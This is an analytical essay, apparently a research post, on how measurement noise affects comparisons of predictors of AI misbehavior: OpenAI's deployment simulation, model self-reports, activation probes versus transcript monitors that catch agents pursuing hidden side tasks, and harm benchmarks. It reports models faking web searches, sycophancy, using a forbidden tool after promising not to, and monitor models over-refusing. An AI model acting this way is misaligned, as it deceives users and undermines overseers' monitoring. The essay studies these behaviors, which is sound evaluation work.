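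Readers can use this information to make corrections that the original researchers did not. Moss gives an example from psychology that uses only published summaries. One study of 2,544 people found a correlation of 0.38 between self-esteem and perseverance. Two other studies, of 260 and 152 people, had reported reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.68 for the two questionnaires. The corrected correlation is 0.53, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.59, but it is less reliable the more the groups in the three studies differ. Moss's calculation also uses the number of questions in each questionnaire, which corresponds to the number of replicates in a repeated AI evaluation.

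Researchers who test a signal in several deployments should report both its average validity and how much that validity varied. Structured interviews have the highest average validity in Sackett and colleagues' list, at 0.42, but the middle 80% of their estimated validities runs from 0.18 to 0.66. Biographical questionnaires average 0.38, and the bottom of the same range is 0.26. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer the questionnaire. A developer choosing a single signal to monitor many products could likewise reasonably prefer one with a slightly lower average validity that varies less.

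## A test on real deployments: OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT misbehavior

A comparison of predictors is most useful when it tests them all against the same record of misbehavior in real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had the data to do this. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, made similar forecasts retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and compared the forecasts with counts from real conversations. They published no reliabilities, but some repeated measurements in their tables and OpenAI's safety reports give a rough idea of how noisy the signals and the outcome were.

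### How the study worked

The method, deployment simulation, uses real conversations to test a model before its release. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another OpenAI model grades that reply, using a fixed prompt for each category of misbehavior. If the grader flags 25 in 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast for real use is the same rate. After release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to users.

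One advantage of replaying real conversations is that the replays rarely look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified nearly every transcript from traditional evaluations as a test, but only 5.1% of the replays, about the same share as for real traffic.

The study tracks 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and extremism, and the other nine mostly involve misleading the user, for example by inventing the results of a web search. The data consist of about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. They leave out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chats.

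Simulation had two rivals:

- **Difficult prompts.** OpenAI keeps a set of prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and reports the share of unsafe answers each new model gives. The set covers nine of the disallowed-content categories.
- **The previous rate.** This forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did.

To convert scores on difficult prompts into rates of misbehavior in real use, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category. Each line related the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to their real rates on a logarithmic scale.

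For GPT-5.4, the outcome period ran from day 7 to day 21 after release. All the predictors were scored against the same record, so none had an easier outcome to predict, but chance errors across so few categories could still have affected which one scored best. The counts for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 covered about 14, 4 and 7 weeks respectively, so changes from one model to the next are measured over periods of different lengths.

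### The results

| Comparison | Simulation | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of 13 large changes | 12 right | Difficult prompts: 7 right |
| Direction of all 27 changes | 20 right | Difficult prompts: 16 right |
| GPT-5.4 rates, nine categories | Better in 6 | Difficult prompts: better in 3 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, all 20 categories | Better in 11 | Previous rate: better in 9 |

A change is large if the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The directional results cover three model-to-model transitions for each of the nine categories in the difficult prompts.

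To compare the rate forecasts, the researchers scored each one by how improbable it made the count that followed:

score = −(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of replies, and *K* is the number flagged. Lower scores are better. A forecast of zero would get an infinitely bad score after a single incident, so they turned counts into forecasts with the formula (K + ½) / (N + 1).

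These steps account for chance in which conversations are sampled, but not for a grader's mistakes or an unusual fortnight. The score also gives most weight to common misbehavior. The penalty for forecasting half the true rate is a hundred times as large in a category with 300 incidents per 100,000 replies as in one with 3.

By this score, simulation was no better overall than the previous rate (p = 0.66), because two large errors canceled its gains elsewhere. It forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 322. It was also off by a factor of 21 on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

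Simulation did better on average than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say that this result is not confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error in their calculation of the difficult-prompt forecasts, which raised the p-value from 0.006. They had also registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Fixing this mistake moved simulation from slightly better than the previous rate on average to slightly worse. A July 2026 revision of the paper changed some wording but none of these numbers.

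The forecasts in this analysis were also made after the release. The researchers registered a first set in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a new set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either rival (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), its safety report for the release, suggests that the April improvements mattered a lot. GPT-5.4's real rates changed by a large factor in four of the nine categories, and the card's simulated rates had the right direction only for extremism. They indicated that hate speech and sexual content involving minors would fall, but both rose, and that help with violent wrongdoing would rise, but it fell. The April forecasts predicted the right direction in all four categories.

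That comparison, which is not in the paper, is somewhat unfair to simulation. The card compared a simulated rate for GPT-5.4 with a real rate for GPT-5.2. The paper simulates both models, so some of the simulation's bias cancels out. Still, none of the 13 calls in the headline result comes from a forecast made before the model's release.

### How much depends on extremism

The difficult prompts have six misses on large changes, and three of these are ties, which the study counts as misses. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not show a change in either direction.

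Without the extremism rows, simulation is right on 9 of 10 large changes and the difficult prompts on 7. Across changes of every size, simulation is right on 17 of 24 and the difficult prompts on 16. These are recounts of the study's table, which Williams and colleagues do not report. The methods still disagree on two large changes, both concerning violent wrongdoing, which is too few to show that one method is better.

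A developer can't learn from a tie whether extremist content will become more common, so it is fair to count the ties against this set of prompts. But they are weak evidence against testing with difficult prompts in general, because harder questions about extremism might have separated the models.

Simulation's three correct predictions about extremism are also fragile. They are based on simulated rates of 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000, so in a sample of 200,000 replies, each rate would come from at most four flagged replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, warns that the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. GPT-5's real rate of extremist content was below that limit.

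Scores of zero also made the rate forecasts from the difficult prompts less accurate. Each forecast line was fitted to only three earlier models, and such a line is least reliable outside the range of scores used to fit it. On non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier models gave unsafe answers to between 7.7% and 16.3% of the prompts, and GPT-5.4 gave none. Extending the line to a score of zero produced a forecast of 0.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, the forecast was 0.1 and the real rate was 4.6. These two categories account for about 60% of simulation's total advantage in the test with p = 0.047, and sexual content accounts for nearly all the rest.

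The two signals can also be compared by the size of the changes, without fitting lines to three models. Excluding extremism and the one other row with a score of zero leaves 23 changes. On a logarithmic scale, the real changes have a correlation of 0.54 with the simulated changes and 0.59 with the changes in difficult-prompt scores. These correlations, again calculated from the study's table, are far too close to rank. Even if the 23 rows were independent, the 95% interval for the 0.54 would run from 0.16 to 0.78, but about half of the real rates appear in two successive changes, so the rows are not independent.

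### Why a correlation of 0.91 says little about the new model

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs of category and deployment. Most of that correlation reflects differences between categories that persist across models. In GPT-5.4's deployment, the most common category was nearly 150 times as frequent as the rarest, while a typical category's rate differed from the previous model's by a factor of only about 1.5.

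The previous rate contains no information about the new model. Even so, across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, its correlation with the real rates on a logarithmic scale is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for simulation. The median error is a factor of 1.53 for the previous rate and 1.47 for simulation. These four figures are calculated from the study's table of forecasts. A grader that is too strict in one category and too lenient in another could also raise all these correlations, because it would distort the forecast and the outcome in the same way.

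Simulation came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues point out that simulation therefore does better where it matters most. But this split favors simulation because it selects the categories where the previous rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and no one could have identified those categories before release. The directional test doesn't have this problem, because selecting large changes doesn't give either signal an advantage in predicting their direction.

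### How repeatable the measurements were

The researchers also tracked misbehavior week by week under the three earlier models. In the median category, misbehavior varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive deployments. The change between models was larger only for the most variable quarter of categories.

This means that another fortnight could have given a noticeably different outcome, and that a small change between two models may have little to do with the models. The model may still make a difference. OpenAI edited system prompts during the deployments, and a single week's count has more sampling noise than a whole deployment's.

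The system card allows a rough estimate of how much this matters, because it reports GPT-5.2's real rates as OpenAI first measured them. The harassment rate was almost the same in the card and the paper (55.9 and 56.0 per 100,000), but the rates differed more for sexual content (59.5 and 88.7) and hate speech (27.1 and 17.8). Across the ten categories with any incidents in the card, the two sets of rates have a correlation of 0.96 on a logarithmic scale. The outcome is therefore a very reliable record of which categories are common.

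The measurements are less reliable for changes between models. Subtracting one model's rate from another's removes the lasting differences between categories but keeps the errors from both measurements. On the logarithmic scale, the variance of the gaps between the two GPT-5.2 measurements is 0.08, and the variance of the measured changes between models, excluding extremism, is 0.30. The reliability of the changes is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.7. This estimate counts all of the gap between the two GPT-5.2 measurements as error, though some of it may come from revised graders or different weeks.

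With a reliability of 0.7, the outcome-only correction raises the two correlations with real changes from 0.54 and 0.59 to about 0.64 and 0.71, without changing their order. But noise does affect which changes count as large. If the card's rates for GPT-5.2 were correct, GPT-5.4's changes in hate speech and violent wrongdoing would no longer count as large, and its rise in sexual content would. Simulation wrongly predicted a fall in sexual content, while the difficult prompts correctly predicted a rise.

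OpenAI also retested the difficult prompts, publishing new scores for older models when it released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2's share of unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 7.3% for hate speech, and from 0.9% to 5.2% for sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.4 looked less safe than GPT-5.2 in both categories on the old scores but looks safer on the new ones, which would turn two of the difficult prompts' seven correct calls into misses. Excluding extremism, both sets of scores cover twelve changes, and the old and new measurements of those changes correlate at about 0.6.

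That is only a rough estimate of reliability, because the two sets may differ for reasons other than chance. OpenAI retests the latest version of each model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that revised graders, datasets and policies generally make scores from different cards incomparable. Graders also make mistakes that repeating the test would not average out. For example, GPT-5.5's score for hate speech was too low because the grader had counted translations of hateful text as violations, although OpenAI's policies allow them.

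No comparable retest exists for the simulated changes, so the full correction is impossible for this pair of signals. The forecast of sexual content for GPT-5.4 nearly doubled between March and April, from 47.1 to 92.1 per 100,000, but the researchers had changed the method in between, so the two forecasts can't serve as a retest. By the break-even rule, correction would put simulation (0.54) ahead of the difficult prompts (0.59) if the reliability of the simulated changes were below about 0.5, but nobody has measured that reliability.

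### A miss that more data would not fix

Simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Using the previous rate, 11.0, as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 3. To find out why such forecasts went wrong, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after release. Since the model and the conversations are the same, any gap between those replays and GPT-5.4's actual behavior must come from the replay setup or from chance. Comparing these replays with replays on GPT-5.2's conversations then shows how much the change in what users asked affected the results.

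The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses to generate replies, and they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking needs a browser tool, so an unrealistic setup could easily suppress it.

This is systematic error, so neither more replays nor a correction for unreliability would have reduced it, but better engineering can. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a judge model mistook the replay for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model could consult the code, the original session and records of past tool use, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

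Simulation can also find a new kind of misbehavior, even when its estimate of the rate is wrong. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. The previous rate could not have, because it covers only misbehavior that someone has already counted. This is a single case, found in retrospect, and the behavior was fairly common.

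### What the comparison can settle

The raw comparison is the right one for a developer choosing among these tools as they stand. Ties, crude fitted lines and unrealistic replays are all faults of the tools, and correcting for them would make the tools look better than they are. On the raw comparison, simulation forecasts real rates better than this set of difficult prompts does, though the evidence is modest. Simulation has not been shown to beat the previous rate, which takes almost no work to compute.

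A developer could improve on both predictors by multiplying the previous model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the previous model's simulated rate. This would cancel any bias that affects both simulations by the same factor. In the nine GPT-5.4 categories where the table has simulated rates for both models, the average error is a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.5 for simulation alone and 1.6 for the previous rate alone. Nine categories chosen after the fact are weak evidence, but the idea would be easy to test on the next release.

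The study can't settle whether replayed conversations are more informative than difficult prompts in principle. Scores stuck at zero and lines fitted to three models put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage, as did the setup for simulation. A fair test would use several independent sets of difficult prompts, including harder ones on extremism, and several replays on separate samples of conversations. It would then estimate how reliably each signal measures *changes* between models, because almost any signal would have high reliability across categories.

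The researchers also ran the same simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent ChatGPT traffic. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and with WildChat the simulation identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. The models, graders and method were the same, so the increase in error is decent evidence that it helps to use conversations like those the new model will face. Different sample sizes may explain a little of the increase, but the difference in accuracy was highly significant (p = 0.0001).

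## Other published comparisons and how they handled reliability

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts against real conversations after a release. Most other researchers have to use behavior in tests as the outcome, and they usually record it at about the same time as the signal, so their comparisons largely avoid the problem of unequal horizons but can't show how quickly a signal loses accuracy after release. The studies also treat noise very differently. Two from 2026 estimated reliabilities and used them. For several others, the break-even rule gives the amount of noise that would reverse the published order.

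### Self-reports against human ratings

Contreras compared the questionnaire answers of 25 models with people's ratings of the same models' behavior. Each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, and 151 people rated 300 of the resulting 2,500 answers on five traits. A typical model's score on a trait is the average of 37 ratings. The models answered the questionnaires from 19 to 26 March 2026 and the behavioral prompts from 24 to 27 March, so the two were at most eight days apart.

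To estimate the outcome's reliability, Contreras split each model's ratings into random halves a thousand times, correlated the halves across models and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. The full correction then gave these results:

| Trait | Observed r | Outcome reliability | Fully corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
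| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Guardedness, a model's tendency to refuse and to warn, is the most informative row. Its ratings are the most reliable of the five, so people see stable differences in how cautious the models are, but the models' self-reports correlate slightly negatively with those ratings.

Nearly all of the correction comes from noise in the ratings. Contreras estimated the questionnaire's reliability from the agreement between two halves of the 30 runs. This was at least 0.965, so correcting for it raises a correlation by less than 2%. That estimate suits conclusions about this questionnaire, but for conclusions about self-reports in general, the replicates should include other question formats. The two formats Contreras tried ranked the models in unrelated orders, so there is no positive reliability across formats to divide by. The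 low corrected correlations are therefore good evidence against this questionnaire, but weaker evidence that no questionnaire could do better.

The corrected correlation of 0.71 for verbosity is quite uncertain. The interval around the observed 0.40 runs from −0.18 to +0.70, and dividing both ends by the same ceiling of 0.56 widens it to between −0.32 and more than 1. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. Attenuation is unlikely to explain that low correlation, because an average over 100 answers per model should contain little noise. Contreras suggests that the self-reports track unrequested extras, such as caveats and offers of further help, more than length. Their correlation with a count of such offers was higher, at 0.35.

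Contreras also had three language models judge the answers. The judges' ratings have an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.09 for the self-reports. On responsiveness, the correlations are 0.59 and 0.18. By the break-even rule, correcting for measurement error would put the self-reports ahead on responsiveness only if their reliability were less than a tenth of the judges'. The self-reports' reliability across runs is 0.99, which rules this out.

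The judges had an advantage that the rule doesn't account for, because they rated some of the same answers that people rated. An unusually blunt answer would move both scores. When Contreras limited the judges' scores to the 300 answers that people had seen, average agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.58, even though scores based on fewer answers should be noisier. Chance variation in the shared answers would produce that rise, but so might Contreras's choice of 300 answers that covered the full range of the judges' scores.

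Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but 0.18 with people's. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the 0.18 only to 0.26, so the choice of raters mattered more than the correction. A developer who had checked the questionnaire only against the judges would have thought it about twice as good as it looks against people's ratings, even after the correction. With 25 models, the difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, with no adjustment for testing several traits).

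A mistake in an earlier version of the analysis had a larger effect than the correction did. On some questions, a higher answer indicates less of the trait, and the earlier scores did not reverse those answers. For guardedness, the faulty scores had a correlation of −0.42 with the correct ones. Contreras had calculated the reliabilities from correctly reversed answers, but the validity analysis used the faulty scores, so the reliabilities did not reveal the mistake.

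### A reliability threshold set in advance

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether a model can forecast its own behavior from one situation to another. It uses nine evaluations and twelve configurations of nine models, with the three largest run both with and without reasoning. The unit of analysis is the *condition*, one kind of situation within an evaluation. In the flattery test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the outcome is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. Each correlation covers one configuration on one evaluation and uses 7 to 33 conditions.

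Before scoring the final test data, Blandfort and Pawar decided to drop any combination of configuration and evaluation whose outcome had a reliability below 0.5. The rule looks only at measured behavior, so it can't favor one signal over another. It removed six of the 108 combinations. Nine more dropped out because the configuration never showed the behavior in any condition, which leaves nothing to correlate. For the other 93, the researchers report both the raw correlations and the outcome-only correction:

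| Signal | Mean observed r | Median corrected r |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast of itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model's choice of which of two situations is riskier for it | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Model's forecast of itself, from the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Same items, about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Average of other models' forecasts of themselves | 0.35 | 0.47 |
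| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 | 0.69 |

In the right-hand column, the choice between two situations moves ahead of the forecast from exact items. The order changes because one column holds means and the other medians, and because the choice format did not apply to one of the nine evaluations. Correcting only for measurement error in the outcome never changes the order of signals that share an outcome.

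Noise in the forecasts doesn't explain self-report's weak performance either. Repeated forecasts had a split-half reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, so fully correcting for noise would raise self-report's correlation of 0.04 by at most 12%. For self-report to overtake the average of other models' behavior as a predictor, its reliability would have to be less than 1% of the measured value.

Other models' forecasts correlated more strongly with a model's behavior than its own forecasts did (0.35 against 0.24), but this compares an average of ten or eleven forecasters with one. Blandfort and Pawar also scored each configuration's answers individually. These correlated 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and 0.25 with the behavior of the others. One other model therefore forecasts about as well as the model itself, and averaging accounts for the rest of the lead. Averaging eleven forecasters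 would raise the correlation from 0.25 to 0.35 if their answers correlated at about 0.46 with each other. This supports the researchers' main conclusion that the forecasts describe AI assistants in general, but it does not show that a model predicts its own behavior less well than another model does.

A similar confusion arises when forecasters see a record of the model's past behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the other models from their records better than they predicted themselves (0.28 against 0.19), but this may be because it is better at reading such records. When the same model read its own record and those of others, its accuracy was nearly the same (0.24 for its own and 0.25 for the others).

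Blandfort and Pawar's reliability estimates may be too high because they simulate pairs of repeat measurements by treating each measured rate as the true one. Measured rates already contain noise, so they are more spread out than true rates. If each simulated repeat has as many samples as the original, a true reliability of 0.50 will come out as 0.67, and pure noise will come out at about 0.50, which is the threshold. If each repeat has half as many samples, a true 0.50 will come out correctly. Some very noisy combinations may therefore have passed, depending on the number of samples per repeat. The noise would weaken every signal's correlation in those combinations without changing which signal had the better true scores.

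Dropping the constant outcomes limits what can be concluded about safety from the study. On PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent under pressure uses a forbidden tool, every model said that it would never do so. GPT-5.5 was correct, as it never used the tool in any of the ten test conditions, but a correlation across conditions cannot measure the accuracy of a constant prediction. Self-reports could therefore still help someone choose between models, though some models used the tool after saying they never would, which is a reason for doubt. Correcting for random error would also not remove the bias in models' forecasts about themselves. Across the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, models' forecasts from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question named the model itself than when it concerned AI agents in general.

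The researchers also tried a behavioral signal. Another model wrote new scenarios from each description, and the model under test played through 50 exchanges per condition. The average correlation was only 0.14, but it was 0.56 in scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die, compared with 0.19 for self-report. Showing the exact test items to the model that wrote the scenarios lowered the 0.56 to 0.27, because the new scenarios copied the format of the originals without recreating the pressure. More runs of those scenarios would have reduced random error but not fixed this problem.

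### Probes and monitors that read transcripts

Comparisons of probes with transcript monitors usually report AUROCs near the top of the scale, where even a little noise matters a lot. Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and used them to detect agents pursuing a hidden side task. The unit of analysis is one step of an agent's work. A judge model, Claude Haiku 5.5, marked the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones count as bad, while earlier steps and all steps by honest agents count as good.

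| Test | Size | Best probe | Best text monitor | Break-even reliability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 14 scenarios, 700 episodes | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.80 |
| BashArena | 628 tasks, 3,140 episodes | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.93 |

The last column applies the AUROC version of the break-even rule. After correction, the monitor would outperform the probe on SHADE-Arena if its within-class reliability were below 80% of the probe's, and on BashArena if it were below 93%. A monitor's suspicion scores can vary when it rereads a transcript, while a trained probe's readings hardly vary, and a modest amount of this variation could put the monitor ahead on BashArena. These thresholds are rough because the formula assumes normal curves.

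This possibility matters little to a developer choosing a tool today, because benefiting from it would require averaging several monitor scores for every step, and the monitors already cost orders of magnitude more to run than the probes. It matters more to someone asking whether a model's activations contain more information about sabotage than its actions do, a question that a lead of one percentage point or less doesn't settle.

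Label errors make the full correction even less certain. Suppose 1% of the steps in each class have the wrong label. A perfect signal would then have an AUROC of 0.99, and correcting for the labels would raise the SHADE-Arena figures to 0.997 and 0.987. The two signals would stay in the same order, but the break-even ratio would fall from 0.80 to about 0.66. With AUROCs this high, a developer should check how accurate the labels are before estimating the reliability of either signal.

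Errors shared with the labels probably favor the monitors. Like the judge, the monitors are language models that read the agent's actions, so they could misread the same step in the same way. The probe reads activations and was trained on other transcripts, so its lead is unlikely to come from such errors.

The probe takes its reading after a question to the agent, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The score is the difference between the readings for the answers "Yes" and "No", which cancels anything in the context that shifts both. The score can still vary with the choice of question, and rerunning the probe with the same question would miss that variation. On BashArena the researchers needed a more specific question, about a hidden side task, because the vaguer one raised false alarms in long episodes. Anyone estimating how well the method would work on a new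 kind of task should treat these questions as replicates.

The comparison also leaves out some strong alternatives. The monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 blocked too many requests to serve as monitors on SHADE-Arena. Good detection also may not help with every task. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which methods that read a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit other models. The signal in such an audit is the agent's verdict, which depends on how well the agent uses a tool as well as on the tool's accuracy.

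A much larger gap appears when the monitor reads a written description of the activations. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested models trained to turn an activation into an English explanation. A judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from fluent false ones, using 96 conversations for one monitored model and 93 for another. On a scale where 0% is the judge's performance with the evidence shuffled and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the transcript. When it read the explanation, it scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other.

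The transcript had an unfair advantage on this task because it determines which account is true. A second task removes that advantage by having monitors judge whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. The transcript can't settle this, so the true answer comes from running the model again without the hint. A simple probe could recover the true answer from the activations, but monitors reading the explanations recovered little of it. The explanations never mentioned the hint. Because this information is lost systematically when activations are converted to text, averaging more explanations would probably not help.

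### Could noise explain why harm benchmarks disagree?

Safety benchmarks can serve as signals for one another. If two benchmarks agree only weakly, they may be measuring different things or measuring the same thing badly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five harm benchmarks on 13 open models, three of them altered to remove refusals. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, which is a judge model with its instructions, and applied every scorer to every set of prompts. Each model answered each prompt once. They report no reliabilities and do not correct for measurement error.

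It does apply what amounts to a reliability check by excluding the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer from its comparisons of models. That scorer marked 97.4% of answers to the benchmark's own prompts as unsafe, which leaves almost no differences between models to measure.

Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation 0.155 versus 0.099). Sampling noise can't explain the difference, because all the scorers rated the same answers. The noise affects only the comparison of prompt sets, so removing it would make the gap larger. The evidence is still modest, because the pattern held for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05).

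The more difficult question concerns particular kinds of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how well benchmarks agree about the same category, and how well different categories agree within one benchmark. The figures are average rank correlations across the 13 models:

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Other categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
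| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The correlations in the right-hand column limit how noisy the scores can be. Privacy scores correlate 0.685 with other categories in the same benchmark. Noise lowers correlations, so the privacy scores must have a reliability of at least 0.685², or 0.47, even if the true scores are identical and the other categories have no noise. Two privacy tests with that reliability would correlate 0.47 if they measured the same thing. The observed average is 0.290, so noise can't explain all of the disagreement, but it could explain a large part, since the corrected correlation could be as high as 0.290 / 0.47, or 0.62. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.75 for hate and 0.65 for political campaigning. For fraud and adult content, noise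 could account for all of the disagreement.

These limits are approximate because the published figures average over benchmarks and use ranks. If one benchmark is much noisier than another, noise could lower the privacy correlation further, to about 0.37, which is still above 0.290.

The argument also holds only if errors in different categories are independent. Sampling luck is independent across categories because each has its own prompts, but a judge's reaction to a model's writing style can raise or lower that model's score in every category. That would inflate the right-hand column without making the privacy scores any better. Noise from asking the models only once therefore can't be the whole explanation, but differences between judges could be.

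When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that divided the scorers most, they found signs that some scorers treat a refusal that goes on to explain the topic as unsafe, while others require usable instructions. The crossed design allows a direct test of whether the scorers cause the disagreement, by comparing the privacy rankings from two sets of prompts under one scorer. If those rankings agree well, the scorers are the cause.

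With only 13 models, the results could also owe a lot to chance. A single rank correlation of 0.29 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, and averaging over pairs of benchmarks narrows it less than one might expect, because the same models appear in every pair. The small margins at the top of the table are meaningless with so few models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell observe that four of their ten categories agree better across benchmarks than with other categories, but three of the four do so by less than 0.01.

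Noise may also explain some of the reported instability in the middle of the rankings. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination of prompts and scorer, while a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. Models with similar true scores would change places under any noisy measurement. Collecting a second answer to each prompt would double the number of answers to generate and judge, but it would make it possible to estimate the reliability of every category and how much of this movement comes from sampling.

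### Altruism: what models associate, claim and choose

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared two predictors of altruistic behavior across 24 models, without reporting reliabilities or correcting for measurement error. In a word-association test, each model sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. In a questionnaire, each model rated its own altruism on 15 items. The outcome was the share of altruistic answers when the model had to choose between helping itself and helping others, or advise a friend who faced that choice. Word associations correlated with this outcome at 0.22 (interval −0.19 to 0.57), and self-reports at 0.36 (interval −0.04 to 0.66).

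The published figures allow a rough estimate of the outcome's reliability. Each model made 51 choices, and the average share of altruistic ones was 65.6%. If each choice were independently altruistic with that probability, each model's rate would have a standard error of 6.7 points. The rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the reliability is 1 − (6.7 / 8.8)², or about 0.42. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes answers more repeatable than this calculation assumes, so reliability across reruns is probably higher. The outcome-only correction would therefore raise the correlations to at most 0.34 and 0.56. Reliability across new scenarios could be lower because the test has only 17.

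After correction for reliability, word associations would overtake self-report if their reliability were less than 38% of self-report's. Reruns would probably not show a reliability that low. One model's association score was 0.998 on a scale that ends at 1, which is possible only if it classified hundreds of words, and with that many words a rerun would barely change the score. Andric attributes the weak correlation to the 42% of models that scored above 0.9, close to the maximum. Such a ceiling hides real differences between models, and dividing by a reliability does not restore them. Also, 24 models are too few to rank signals whose intervals overlap this much. In Andric's pilot study of eight models, the correlation for word associations was −0.63.

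Noise is a bigger problem for the study's main proposal, a "calibration gap" between self-reported and measured altruism. Andric calls a model well calibrated if the gap is within 5 points. A model with no true gap could fall outside that band up to 45% of the time, because the standard error in the choices is as high as 6.7 points. If a model makes fewer altruistic choices by chance, it looks both less altruistic and more overconfident, so the two judgments are not independent evidence. The self-reports and choices are also on different scales. The average self-report of 77.5% is a rescaled rating of 5.65 out of 7, not a forecast that the model will choose altruistically 77.5% of the time.

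### Self-reports in the same conversation and in a separate one

Signals and outcomes can share errors when both come from one conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on four tasks, sometimes asking about a behavior and measuring it in the same conversation and sometimes using separate ones. The unit is a single run, with about 54 runs for each model and task. They also checked how consistent the self-reports and the behavior were between the two arrangements:

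| Task | r, same conversation | r, separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

If the last two columns were used as reliabilities, fully correcting the correlations from separate conversations would give 0.88 for honesty, 0.39 for risk-taking and −0.92 for implicit bias. It would give no value for sycophancy, because the behavior's reliability would be negative.

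The correlation between the two arrangements can't be used to estimate reliability, because in one of them the model has just answered questions about the behavior, and those questions can change what it does next. For Qwen 235B, sycophancy in the two arrangements correlated at −0.96. Random error can't produce a strongly negative correlation, so the questionnaire must have affected the behavior. To estimate reliability, the researchers would need to measure the behavior twice, each time in a fresh conversation. Until then, the −0.07 for sycophancy could mean either that self-reports are irrelevant or that sycophancy varies so much from run to run that no signal could predict it.

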